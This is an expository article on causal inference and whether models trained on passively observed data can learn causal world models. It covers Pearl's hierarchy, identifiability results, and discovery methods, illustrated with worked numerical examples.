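# Can models trained only on passively observed data learn causal world models?

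## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A machine-learning system learns passively when it has no control over the events in its training data or over which of them are recorded. Language models begin this way, by learning to predict text that people have already written. A causal world model is a model of an environment that correctly predicts what will happen if someone intervenes to change something in it, not just what usually comes next. Researchers disagree about whether passive learning can produce such a model. They disagree partly about the evidence, but a good part of the disagreement comes from using the same words for different questions.

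The standard example is a barometer. When air pressure drops, the barometer's reading falls, and a little later a storm arrives. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey used this example in 1969 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Probabilistic Causation*). Someone who has watched the barometer for a year can forecast storms from it quite well, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause a storm. Nobody pushed the needle during that year, so the watcher's forecasts would be just as good if they believed that falling needles cause storms.

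### Seeing, doing and imagining

Let X stand for the barometer reading, Y for a storm and Z for the air pressure. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of a storm on days when the reading is x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of a storm when somebody sets the reading to x from outside, so that the pressure no longer affects it. Setting a variable in this way is called an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* works through the barometer case. Observing the reading changes the probability of a storm, so P(Y | X = x) differs from the overall probability P(Y), but P(Y | do(X = x)) equals P(Y) because setting the reading has no effect on whether a storm occurs.

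Human action is neither necessary nor sufficient for an intervention in this sense. Suppose the experimenter checks the pressure first, then moves the needle to match. Storms still follow low readings, because the needle's position still depends on the pressure. If a randomising device sets the needle's position instead, the connection disappears. The same encyclopedia entry describes a second problem, in which a doctor gives patients a useless drug and they recover because they believe in the treatment. Recovery is then correlated with taking the drug, although the drug itself does nothing. An intervention on X must therefore be independent of whatever else affects Y, and it may affect Y only through X.

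The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about causes into three levels, called seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers what we can learn about one thing by observing another, such as what we can learn about a disease from a symptom. Doing covers what would follow from an action, such as whether my headache will go if I take an aspirin. Imagining covers how a past case would have turned out if something had been different, which we need to know to judge whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache. These examples come from *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*. A model that can answer questions at the imagining level can also answer those at the other two, but the reverse does not hold.

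People often confuse doing with imagining. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, borrow an example that shows the difference. Someone offers $10,000 for correctly guessing a coin flip, and a player guesses heads and loses. At the level of doing, guessing heads instead of tails has no effect on average, since either guess wins half the time. But this player guessed heads and lost, so at the level of imagining, guessing tails would have won $10,000.

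A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects, and the arrows never form a loop. In the barometer's graph, one arrow goes from pressure to the reading and another from pressure to the storm, with none between the reading and the storm. Pressure is a confounder because it affects both the supposed cause and the supposed effect, which makes them correlated. Confounders often go unrecorded. In another example from Wang and colleagues, people who join a job-training programme do better at finding work, but motivated people are more likely both to join and to find work anyway. On the graph, do(X = x) means erasing every arrow that points into X and leaving the rest alone.

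The graph does not show how strong the influences are or what form they take. A structural causal model does. As Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it, such a model has four parts:

- background variables, whose values come from outside the model;
- the variables that the model explains;
- one function for each explained variable, which computes its value from its direct causes and from background variables;
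- a probability distribution over the background variables.

A causal model generates observational data by drawing the background variables at random and running the functions. The intervention do(X = x) is represented by replacing the function for X with the constant x, keeping everything else the same, and running the model again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill whose flame equals the gas level times the igniter (1 if pressed, 0 if not). Pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting it with a match sets the flame to a value that doesn't depend on the igniter. This changes how the meat cooks but doesn't move the gas knob.

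Bareinboim and colleagues also invent a small population of patients in which seeing and doing give opposite answers about whether a drug helps. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease. With the drug, every resistant patient survives and every other patient dies. Without it, 70% of the resistant patients survive and 30% of the others. Only resistant patients develop high blood pressure, and doctors mostly give the drug to patients who have it. In the records, 74% of treated patients survive, against 32% of untreated ones. But 25% would survive if everyone were given the drug, and 40% if no one were. The drug is harmful on average but looks beneficial in the records because the doctors mostly gave it to patients it helps. The model can also be used for imagining what would have happened to the untreated patients who died. Only about 2% of them would have lived had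 they taken the drug.

### What a world model is, and what "causal" adds

The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of the world in their minds and use them to try out actions before taking them. The term "world model" has since spread across machine learning without an agreed meaning, as *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) points out. The paper distinguishes researchers who want a model mainly for understanding the present situation from those who want one mainly for predicting what comes next.

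In one usage, a world model is an internal representation of the current state. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) define this precisely in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*. Roughly, a network contains a world model if some simple function, such as a linear one, can compute a simplified state of the world from the network's internal activity. The world model counts as learned only if no equally simple function could compute the same state directly from the input, a condition that rules out trivial cases. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner's network takes in camera images, outputs motor commands, and in between represents the robot's position on a floor plan. They deliberately do not require the network to be able to simulate the results of actions.

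In reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, a world model is a predictor. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an approximation, within a bounded error, of the probability of each next state given the current state and an action. An agent can plan with such a model by comparing the outcomes it predicts for different actions.

A system can have an internal map of the present without a predictor of what comes next, or the reverse. A program could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe by looking the moves up in a table, though Li and colleagues see little point in calling that a model of the game. The vacuum cleaner might have an exact record of its position but no way to work out where a left turn would take it. For a learner that has to reach goals, the predictor is what matters. An internal map of the present is some evidence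 that a network has learned more than surface patterns, but it does not establish that the network can predict the results of actions.

A predictor that takes actions as inputs is not necessarily causal. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2026) describes a software agent that repeatedly observes a payment update followed by a change in a shipment. The agent can learn that sequence accurately and still predict the wrong result when the agent itself changes the payment, because a hidden factor may have caused both changes. In that case, the outcomes recorded after an action reflect both the action's effect and the circumstances in which somebody chose it.

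This problem goes away when there is no such hidden factor. Madapathi (2026) states in *Outcome-Aware Agents* that if the model has the full state and nothing unobserved drives both action and outcome, then P(outcome | state, action) and P(outcome | state, do(action)) are the same. An ordinary predictor can then learn the right effects from logged actions without any causal methods, provided the log covers the relevant actions and states. Richens and colleagues assume a fully observed environment, which is why they can define a world model without writing "do". "Causal" describes which predictions a model gets right, so a model can be causal without containing a graph.

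*WhatIf* (2026), a paper on robots that handle objects, sets a higher standard, which is that a model should also predict what a different action would have done on the same occasion. Suppose action *a* leads to a random outcome U, distributed symmetrically around zero, and action *b* leads to the same U in one world and to −U in another. A model that predicts each action separately gives identical answers for both worlds. But someone who has seen the outcome of *a* and wonders what *b* would have done on that occasion should answer "the same" in one world and "the opposite" in the other. This is the difference between doing and imagining. An agent that chooses its next action by the probability of each result needs only the level of doing, so most of what follows is about that level.

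### Three kinds of passive data

The term "passively trained" specifies who chose a system's data but not what the data contain, which can vary greatly.

Data are observational if no variable in them had its value set from outside the system. A weather station's archive of air pressures, barometer readings and storms is an example, provided that nobody moved the barometer's needle by hand.

Other data are logs of someone else's actions, such as a hospital's prescriptions or recordings of a person steering a robot arm. Whether a log is interventional depends on how the person chose those actions. In a randomised trial, a coin flip decides who takes the drug, so every row records an intervention in the full sense. The doctors in the invented population looked at blood pressure before prescribing, much as the experimenter looked at the air pressure before moving the needle. They are part of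 the system, so their records are observational data even though they acted. Such a log may still be enough to estimate the drug's effect if it includes what the doctors looked at. Calculating survival for treated and untreated patients separately among those with and without high blood pressure, then averaging across the two blood-pressure groups in proportion to their size, gives the true survival rates of 25% and 40%.

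Finally, there are written reports of experiments that include explanations. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) mentions scientific articles and people's descriptions of how they debugged a program. These record what somebody changed, what happened, and often why. The explanation can be more informative than the result. In one of the paper's set-ups, an agent earns a reward for picking up an object that is unique in colour, shape and texture, so the reward alone cannot reveal which feature counted. The agent can learn that it was the shape from a sentence saying so, provided the sentence is true.

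A learner can therefore be entirely passive while its data are interventional. Lampinen and colleagues point out that experimental data in a scientific paper are still interventional for someone who reads the paper instead of writing it.

### What the learner acquires, and whether it may act later

Passive training might teach a model the causal facts of one world, such as that low pressure brings storms, or that a certain drug kills patients who have no resistance to it. It might also teach a procedure for finding such facts: set each variable in turn, watch what changes, then use whichever variable affects the one you care about. The procedure contains no facts about any particular world, and it can work in worlds whose facts differ from everything in the training data. Lampinen and colleagues ask whether an agent could learn to be a scientist by only reading a textbook of past experiments,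 and then do new ones successfully.

What a system can do after training also matters. A system that only answers questions must already have the information it needs or find it in the question. A robot, or a language model with access to software tools, can also intervene and observe the result.

| What passive training should supply | The learner may not act afterwards | The learner may act afterwards |
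|---|---|---|
| Causal facts of one world | Possible only where the data, with the learner's assumptions, already settle the effect | The same starting point, but the learner can test a belief about the needle by moving it |
| A procedure for finding causes | Useful only if someone else runs the experiments and passes on the results | Possible in principle if the data show people experimenting; the facts come later, from the learner's own actions |

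Sceptics and optimists can both be right if they have different cases in mind, such as a weather archive (the top left cell) for the sceptic and a textbook (the bottom right) for the optimist. Sceptics argue, as Pearl does, that a system working purely from statistics cannot express, let alone answer, the question of what would happen if it acted. Bareinboim and colleagues have proved a theorem in the same spirit. Optimists reply that the records people leave behind are full of interventions, outcomes and explanations, from which a learner can pick up both causal facts and ways to find new ones.

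## Why observational data alone leave causes undetermined

Two coins, X and Y, each land heads half the time, and on 80% of tosses they land the same way up. Write 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Both coins then show 1 on 40% of tosses and both show 0 on another 40%, while each of the two mismatches turns up on 10%. Suppose a learner has watched for so long that it knows these four numbers exactly. At least three different mechanisms could be producing them:

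- X causes Y. X is a fair coin, and Y copies it with probability 0.8 and otherwise takes the opposite value.
- Y causes X. Y is the fair coin, and X copies it with probability 0.8.
- A hidden fair coin H drives both. X always copies H, and Y copies H with probability 0.8.

Now somebody sets X to 1 by hand. If X causes Y, then Y matches X 80% of the time, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.8. If Y causes X, the intervention removes Y's effect on X and Y is still a fair coin, so the probability is 0.5. If the hidden coin H causes both, the probability is also 0.5, because Y still depends on H and not on X.

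*Causal inference via algebraic geometry* (2015) proves that for any model of two binary variables in which one affects the other, there is another with the same joint distribution in which only common causes connect them. Timestamps showing that X always occurs before Y rule out Y causing X, but they don't rule out a hidden common cause of both.

Thomas (2025) argues in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* that a cleverer method can't help either, because a rule that computes the effect of do(X = 1) from the joint distribution alone would have to return both 0.8 and 0.5 for the same input.

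### What the ambiguity costs

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 when Y = 1 and loses 0.1 if it forces X = 1. If it leaves the coins alone, its average reward is 0.5.

| True model | P(Y = 1 given X = 1) | P(Y = 1 given do(X = 1)) | Average payoff from acting | Gain over not acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| Y causes X | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Hidden coin | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

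One way to choose is by regret, which Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, defines as the average welfare lost by following the chosen policy instead of the one somebody who knew the truth would pick. An agent that acts with probability p has a regret of 0.2(1 − p) if X causes Y, and of 0.1p otherwise. The first falls as p rises and the second grows, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at p = 2/3, with a regret of about 0.067 whichever model is true. *Locally Asymptotically Minimax Statistical Treatment Rules Under Partial Identification* (2023) gives the general formula. If the gain from acting could lie anywhere between a loss (L < 0) and a profit (U > 0), the largest possible regret is smallest when the agent acts with probability U/(U − L).

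The reasoning that favors tossing a coin to decide whether to act also leads *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) to give each of two medical treatments to some of the patients when the data can't show which is better. An agent that cares only about its worst average payoff, not its regret, would never act, since leaving the coins alone guarantees 0.5. A Bayesian who gives the first model probability q should act whenever 0.2q exceeds 0.1(1 − q), which means whenever q is above 1/3. Watching more tosses never changes q, because all three models assign the same probability to every possible sequence of tosses.

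Considering only three models also understates the uncertainty. X lands on 1 in half the tosses anyway, so forcing it to 1 changes nothing in those tosses, and they account for Y = 1 in 40% of all tosses. For the other half, the data don't show what Y would be if X were 1. If a model may combine a direct influence with hidden ones, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) can therefore be anything from 0.4 to 0.9. The policy with the lowest worst-case regret is then to act with probability 0.6, and that regret rises to 0.12. The data narrow the range of possible answers, but not enough to determine whether to act.

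If one of the original three models is correct, fifty trials of do(X = 1) would be enough to tell whether X causes Y. Y = 1 should come up about 40 times if it does and about 25 times if it doesn't, and a cut-off at 33 gives the wrong verdict less than 2% of the time in either case. If X turns out to have no effect, the agent will have given up 5 in total, as much as the randomising agent gives up in 75 rounds. The trials would not distinguish "Y causes X" from the hidden coin, because that requires setting Y and seeing whether X follows. This agent has no reason to run that test, since its best action is the same in both cases.

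### Chains, forks and colliders

With three variables, observational data can determine the direction of some arrows. In a chain, X → Z → Y, the outer variables are correlated, but the correlation disappears among cases with the same value of Z. The same is true of a fork, X ← Z → Y, as in the barometer example, where the reading carries no information about storms among days with equal air pressure. In a collider, X → Z ← Y, the outer variables are uncorrelated but become correlated among cases with the same value of Z. For example, suppose a bell rings if either of two independent coins lands heads. Anyone who hears the bell and sees that the first coin is tails knows that the second is heads. With a long enough record, one can therefore distinguish a collider from the other two structures, but not a chain from a fork or from the same chain reversed.

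Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same independences, including those that hold only once other variables are known. In *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (1990), Verma and Pearl gave a graphical test for equivalence. As *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) restates it, the two graphs must connect the same pairs of variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and must have the same colliders whose two causes are not connected to each other.

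Causal graphs that fit the same observational data can predict very different effects of an intervention. Bareinboim and colleagues compare a chain from X through Z to Y with one from Y through Z to X. The first variable in each chain is a fair coin flip, and each later one copies its predecessor with, for example, a 10% error rate. The two chains then generate the same distribution of data, but setting X to 1 raises the probability that Y = 1 to 0.82 in the forward chain and leaves it at 0.5 in the backward one.

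How much remains unknown after perfect observation depends on how many causal graphs share a Markov equivalence class. *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman, 2025) collects results for small graphs, where the average class has fewer than four members. But these averages count every possible graph equally, and most possible graphs are dense. Real causal structures are probably sparse, and the paper proves that sparse random graphs have exponentially large classes. A sparse graph contains many pairs in which one variable has no causes and is the only cause of the other. The arrow in each such pair could point either way, so with k separate pairs, at least 2^k graphs fit the observations equally well. Unmeasured confounders add to the uncertainty, because equivalent graphs may then disagree even about which variables are directly connected.

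### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa, Ibeling and Icard proved that these examples are typical. Suppose M* is the true model among all structural causal models without cycles over a given finite set of variables. A higher level of Pearl's hierarchy (seeing, doing, imagining) *collapses* to a lower one, relative to M*, if every such model that agrees with M* on all statements at the lower level also agrees with it on all statements at the higher level. If doing collapsed to seeing, any of these models that fit the observational data would give the correct effects of actions.

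Bareinboim and colleagues treat two models as the same if they agree on everything at the imagining level. They encode each distinct model as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, which makes it a point in a finite-dimensional space. Their theorem is that the models relative to which any collapse occurs form a set of Lebesgue measure zero. Lebesgue measure extends length, area and volume to any number of dimensions.

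The levels "almost always" stay apart in the sense that, if the true model is drawn at random from any smooth distribution, the probability of a collapse is zero. The exceptions are models in which the results of interventions (doing) fully determine the answers to counterfactual questions (imagining). A learner that only observes has no such exceptions, because in every model, passive observations (seeing) leave some effects of interventions undetermined.

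The proof for that lower step constructs a rival to any true model M*. Suppose first that some variable in M* depends on another. The rival has a single hidden variable whose value is a whole row of the data table, drawn as often as that row occurs under M*, and each observed variable equals its own entry in that row. The rival produces the same observational data as M*, but none of its observed variables affects any other. The hidden-coin model is a small example.

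If nothing in M* affects anything else, the rival needs an effect that doesn't show in the data. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which treatment and recovery look like two independent fair coins. In the rival, each patient has two hidden fair coins, and doctors treat the patients whose coins match. Patients recover if their first coin is heads. Treatment would also cure those whose first coin is tails and whose second is heads, but they are never treated because their coins don't match. Treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75% even though the records show no correlation between treatment and recovery, so a lack of correlation doesn't prove that an action has no effect.

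A large enough neural network can approximate any function, but it is still subject to this limit. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) proves this for neural causal models, which are structural causal models whose functions are neural networks. The paper shows that every structural causal model has a neural counterpart that matches it at all three levels, so the networks are expressive enough. It then shows that the hierarchy theorem still applies. Training a network until it reproduces the observational distribution perfectly does not ensure that it predicts interventions correctly, because other networks fit equally well and give different predictions. For example, a network can represent any of the three two-coin models, and all three fit the observational data equally well. Which one it learns therefore depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the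 training procedure.

### Missing coverage and hidden confounding

Two separate problems can arise when the data are logs of somebody's actions. The invented patients from the previous section, whose doctors mostly gave the drug to people with high blood pressure, illustrate both.

Suppose the doctors had been stricter, giving the drug to every patient with high blood pressure and to nobody else, and had recorded everything. There would be no hidden confounding, because the records would include the only thing that influenced the doctors' choices. About 24% of the patients have high blood pressure, and all of them survive on the drug, but the records don't cover how the other 76% would fare on it. The survival rate if everyone took the drug could therefore be anywhere from 24% to 100%. The true rate is 25%, but data from another million patients treated by the same rule would not narrow that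 range.

Suppose instead that the doctors prescribe as they originally did, sometimes departing from the rule, but the records omit blood pressure. Both options now occur often, so coverage looks adequate, but the missing blood pressure confounds the comparison. More data make this worse, because the estimates converge on the misleading survival rates that make a harmful drug look beneficial. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) treats the general case, in which a system must learn from logs how to choose actions but can't see everything the previous decision-maker saw. The effect of an action is then generally not identifiable without further assumptions or extra information. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) therefore classify watching other agents act as seeing, not doing.

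*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower limit on a learner's error when some combinations of causes never occur in the data. The limit holds even if the learner is told which variables directly affect which, because several complete models still fit the data equally well. If two of these models disagree about 40% of the possible interventions, any answer about one of those interventions is wrong under at least one model, so the learner's error rate is at least 20% under one of them. The limit depends on which combinations have occurred, not on how often, so more data with the same combinations does not lower it.

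Testing on new data of the same kind won't expose the problem. Khanzadeh and colleagues trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures of three handwritten digits, in which ink colour always corresponded to digit size. The classifiers made no errors on new pictures of this kind. The researchers then edited one digit at a time, creating combinations absent from the training pictures, and the classifiers' predictions differed from the shape-based labels in 26% of cases. Labels based on colour alone would have differed from them just as often.

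### How many experiments settle a graph

*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) calculates how many experiments are needed to identify the causal graph over N variables when observation isn't enough. An experiment here means randomising some chosen variables and collecting as much data as necessary, so it may involve thousands of trials. If each experiment can randomise only one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough for any graph with more than two variables, and in the worst case all of them are necessary. If an experiment can randomise many variables at once, independently of each other, the number drops to log₂(N) + 1, with the logarithm rounded down, so a thousand variables would require 10 experiments in the worst case instead of 999.

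Fewer experiments are needed because each one can test many pairs at once. To find the direction of an arrow between two variables, an experiment must randomise one of them and leave the other alone. Randomising half of the variables therefore tests every pair with one member in each half. The next round randomises half of each group, and the splitting continues until every pair has been separated. When the number of variables is a power of two, the procedure needs one more round, without any intervention, to show which pairs are connected at all. For other numbers, such as a thousand, the experimenter can arrange the randomised rounds to supply this information as well.

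These figures assume no hidden confounders, no feedback loops and no bias in which cases get recorded. For systems that may have hidden confounders, Eberhardt and colleagues could only conjecture that N single-variable experiments always suffice, or 2 log₂(N) experiments that can each set several variables. For two coins, the conjecture gives two experiments, setting X and setting Y, and both were needed to separate the three models above.

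Most decisions don't require the full causal graph. Khanzadeh and colleagues propose keeping every model that fits the data, running an intervention for which these models predict different outcomes, discarding those that predicted wrongly, and repeating until the remaining models give the same predictions for every intervention of interest. They used this method to identify what individual image classifiers were responding to, which took an average of 13.6 edits per image. The method's guarantee holds only if the true model is among the initial candidates.

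### Pearl's argument against learning from data alone

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) used the causal hierarchy to argue that machine learning as then practised could not reason about actions. Researchers had objected that deep learning is more than curve-fitting because it aims to predict new cases, not just fit old ones. Pearl replied that "the nature of our objective function does not matter", because a system stays at the level of seeing as long as it optimises some property of the observed data and makes no reference to the world outside them.

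Suppose the same network is trained, from the same starting weights, on tosses of two coins, X and Y, in two different worlds. In the first, X causes Y, and in the second, a hidden coin drives both. The data have the same distribution in both worlds, so any score computed from them, whether it measures prediction, compression or anything else, ranks networks the same way. If the two runs also see the same tosses, they produce the same trained network. That network gives the same answer about do(X = 1) in both worlds, and the answer is wrong in at least one of them. Training on these data therefore can't guarantee a correct answer, although the network could still reach one by chance. If it settled on "X causes Y", it would be right in the first world, but nothing in its data would have favoured that explanation over a hidden coin.

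The argument has two premises, and either can fail. One is that the data are purely observational. In *The Book of Why*, as Xia and colleagues quote it, Pearl limited the verdict to deep-learning systems that "use only rung-one data and do not have a causal model". Records of randomised trials are not rung-one data. When Mackenzie (2023) asked about ChatGPT in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Pearl admitted overlooking the possibility that training text contains causal information which a program can simply cite, and said that the restrictions between levels no longer hold for such data. Pearl still denied that ChatGPT had a causal model of its own, a question covered in the later section on language models.

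In the same interview, Pearl placed reinforcement learning at "level one and three-fourths". A program that has played many games of chess has data on how the moves it tried turned out, but in Pearl's view it can't infer anything from that data about a move it never tried, or about two actions in combination. The coverage problem therefore also applies to a learner that acts.

The other premise is that the learner adds no assumptions of its own. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that determining the effects of actions takes both causal assumptions and the right data. Much of Pearl's 2018 paper is about combining the two, and he never claimed that the combination must fail. One example uses the same correction as for the patients' blood pressure and assumes that a single recorded variable is the only confounder. Pearl notes that no data on the variables involved could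 contradict that assumption.

The assumptions must therefore come from outside the data. Pearl suggested to Mackenzie that people are born with a causal template. A neural network's architecture and training give it biases, which can favour the true causal model in some settings. These biases would be little help in the two-coin example. A bias towards simple explanations, for instance, doesn't favour "X causes Y" over "Y causes X", because the two are mirror images.

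## When causes can be recovered without intervening

A learner can determine what an action would do from observational data if it makes suitable assumptions. An effect is identifiable when, given unlimited data, only one answer fits both the data and the assumptions. Several sets of assumptions can make an effect identifiable, and they differ in how much the learner must know beforehand. If an assumption is false, the method that relies on it usually still returns an answer, with no sign that anything is wrong.

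### A known causal graph

The most demanding assumption is that the learner already knows which variables affect which, though not how strongly. In the job-training example, motivation affects both joining the programme (X) and finding work (Y). The path from X back to motivation and on to Y is a back-door path, meaning that it begins with an arrow into X. If the records include motivation (Z), the learner can average over its levels, as with the patients' blood pressure:

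P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y | X = x, Z = z) P(Z = z)

Take 1,000 invented people:

| | Joined | Of these, found work | Did not join | Of these, found work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated (400) | 300 | 80% | 100 | 70% |
| Others (600) | 60 | 50% | 540 | 40% |

In the raw records, 75% of those who joined the programme found work, against 45% of those who didn't, a gap of 30 percentage points. The formula gives 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 50% = 62% if everyone joined and 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 40% = 52% if nobody did, so the programme raises the share who find work by 10 percentage points.

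*Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (Wu and Robeva, 2026) gives the conditions under which this adjustment is valid. The variables in Z must block every back-door path from X to Y, and X must not affect any of them. Controlling for more variables can therefore make an estimate worse. Suppose the programme and family connections both help people get job interviews, and connections also help them get jobs directly. Among people who got an interview, those who skipped the programme are more likely to have connections, so a comparison within that group would make the programme look less useful than it is. The formula also needs coverage, meaning data on both people who joined and people who did not at every level of motivation.

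If nobody recorded motivation, front-door adjustment may still work. Suppose the programme helps only by giving people a certificate (now Z), which some people also earn elsewhere, and that motivation affects who joins but has no other influence on who gets the certificate. The effect of joining is then

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Z = z | X = x) Σ_x′ P(Y | Z = z, X = x′) P(X = x′)

The first factor is the effect of joining on getting a certificate, which we can estimate directly from the records because nothing confounds the two. The inner sum is the effect of the certificate on finding work. Motivation confounds that effect, but only through joining, so controlling for joining removes the confounding. This assumption is fragile. If motivated participants also pass the final test more often, the formula gives the wrong answer.

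Pearl's do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain "do", covers every other case. The rules are complete, so if they can't turn an effect into a formula without "do", that effect isn't identifiable from the graph. But using them requires the full graph, which people rarely have, as Wu and Robeva note.

### Testing for independence

A learner that doesn't know the graph can recover part of it from colliders. In the earlier example, a bell rings if either of two coins lands heads. Suppose the bell sometimes fails, and a dog often barks at about the time it rings. Barking is correlated with each coin overall, but not among the tosses where the bell rang, nor among those where it stayed silent. If barking set off the bell, barks would be unrelated to the coins. If a passer-by sometimes both rang the bell and alarmed the dog, a ring with both coins on tails would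 be evidence of a passer-by, so barking would depend on the coins even among tosses where the bell rang. Only an arrow from the bell to the dog fits the observed correlations, so ringing the bell by hand would make the dog bark as often as it does after other rings.

This conclusion is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem because methods based on independence tests assume faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph and not from influences that happen to cancel out. The theorem's proof constructs a rival model in which one hidden variable generates every column of the data and the bell has no effect. Faithfulness excludes that model because the two coins would be independent in it only by coincidence.

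Faithfulness is plausible when the strengths of different influences are unrelated. It fails in systems that keep a quantity constant. A good thermostat turns up the heating exactly as much as cold weather requires, so indoor temperature is uncorrelated with outdoor temperature, even though a cold day would chill the house if the heating were off. Bodies regulate temperature and blood sugar in a similar way. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) cites earlier work showing that faithfulness is untestable. Even where faithfulness holds, independence tests recover the graph only up to Markov equivalence, so the direction of many arrows may remain unknown.

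### The shape of the noise

Additive noise models can identify the direction of causation between just two variables. They assume that the effect equals some function of the cause plus a random term that is independent of the cause. For example, X could be the roll of a die, and Y the same number plus 1 if a coin lands heads. Y is then X plus a random term that is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the roll. If Y were the cause, X would have to be a function of Y plus a random term independent of Y. But when Y is 1, X must be 1, and when Y is 7, X must be 6, while when Y is 4, X could be 3 or 4. The size of the random term depends on Y, which violates the assumption, so Y can't be the cause.

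The same asymmetry appears with continuous variables. When a function is fitted in the wrong direction, the residuals (the part of a variable that the function leaves unexplained) usually depend on the supposed cause. According to Reisach and colleagues, the full graph of a linear model without hidden confounders is identifiable if the noise is not Gaussian (bell-shaped), and if the functions are strictly non-linear, the graph is identifiable with any noise distribution. Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2009), in *Causal Inference on Discrete Data using Additive Noise Models*, proved that additive noise models of discrete variables like dice rolls also fit in only one direction, apart from special cases.

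The special cases include some of the simplest systems. In a linear model with Gaussian noise, residuals are independent in both directions. The same is true of the two coins that agree 80% of the time, since "Y copies X with 20% errors" and "X copies Y with 20% errors" describe the same data. The assumption of additive noise can also be false. For example, people's errors in guessing a price tend to grow with the price, so the residuals depend on the price even when the model has the correct causal direction.

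Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, tested methods for inferring which of two variables causes the other. They used 100 real pairs of variables from fields including meteorology, medicine and economics. Some methods could tell cause from effect, and one based on additive noise was among the best, but 100 pairs were too few for statistically significant conclusions.

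Larger tests have mostly used simulated data, and Reisach and colleagues found that in many of these tests, the variables' variances indicate their causal order. In a typical simulation, each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus fresh noise, so variance tends to increase along the causal order. A simple program that sorts the variables by variance and then fits each one to those before it performed as well as NOTEARS and GOLEM, two leading methods for learning causal graphs. When the researchers rescaled every variable to the same variance, these methods no longer recovered the true graph or even its Markov equivalence class.

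In real data, the order of the variances is rarely a clue to the causal order, because variance depends on the units, such as whether a length is recorded in metres or kilometres. In a set of protein measurements, the two orders agreed only 57% of the time, compared with more than 94% in the simulations and 50% expected by chance. This difference undermines much of the evidence that graph-learning programs work in practice. The theorems about noise still hold, and some methods that use them ignore scale altogether.

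### Changes that nobody announces

Data from several places or periods can reveal more than the same amount of data from one. Suppose coin X causes coin Y, which copies it 80% of the time, and one day somebody replaces X with a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. A learner that only sees the tosses would find the following:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| X lands heads | 50% | 90% |
| Y lands heads when X does | 80% | 80% |
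| Y lands heads | 50% | 74% |
| X lands heads when Y does | 80% | 97% |

If X causes Y, only how often X lands heads has changed. If Y causes X, both Y's own behaviour and the way X responds to it must have changed at once, by amounts that happen to leave the second row of the table the same. The first explanation is much more likely if a system's mechanisms change independently and rarely at the same time. The learner doesn't need to know who replaced the coin, or even that anyone did. A new law, a drought or another person's experiment can supply the same information.

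Such changes can partly replace an experiment, but they don't always rule out a hidden common cause. If a hidden coin H drives both X and Y, as in the earlier example, and becomes biased towards heads, the numbers in the table come out exactly the same. To rule out a common cause, the learner needs a change that affects X without affecting H, and can then check whether Y changes too. Experimenters know what their intervention acts on because they chose it, but a learner that comes across a change in its data has to assume or infer what the change acted on.

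With more variables, changes between environments can also show which predictors are causes. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (Weichwald and Peters, 2020) gives a model in which B is random, A equals B plus noise, and C equals A + 5B plus noise, where B and the noise terms each have variance 1. Observing that A is 1 higher raises the best prediction of C by 3.5, but setting A 1 higher raises C by only 1, because the other 2.5 comes from B. If B's variance rises to 4 in a second environment, the predictive slope on A alone rises from 3.5 to 5, while a model that uses both A and B keeps its slopes of 1 and 5. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) introduced a method based on this stability. It keeps every model that predicts equally well in all environments, and with high probability the causal model is among them. The method also keeps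 many wrong models if the environments hardly differ, and it rejects the causal model if a change affects how C itself responds to its causes.

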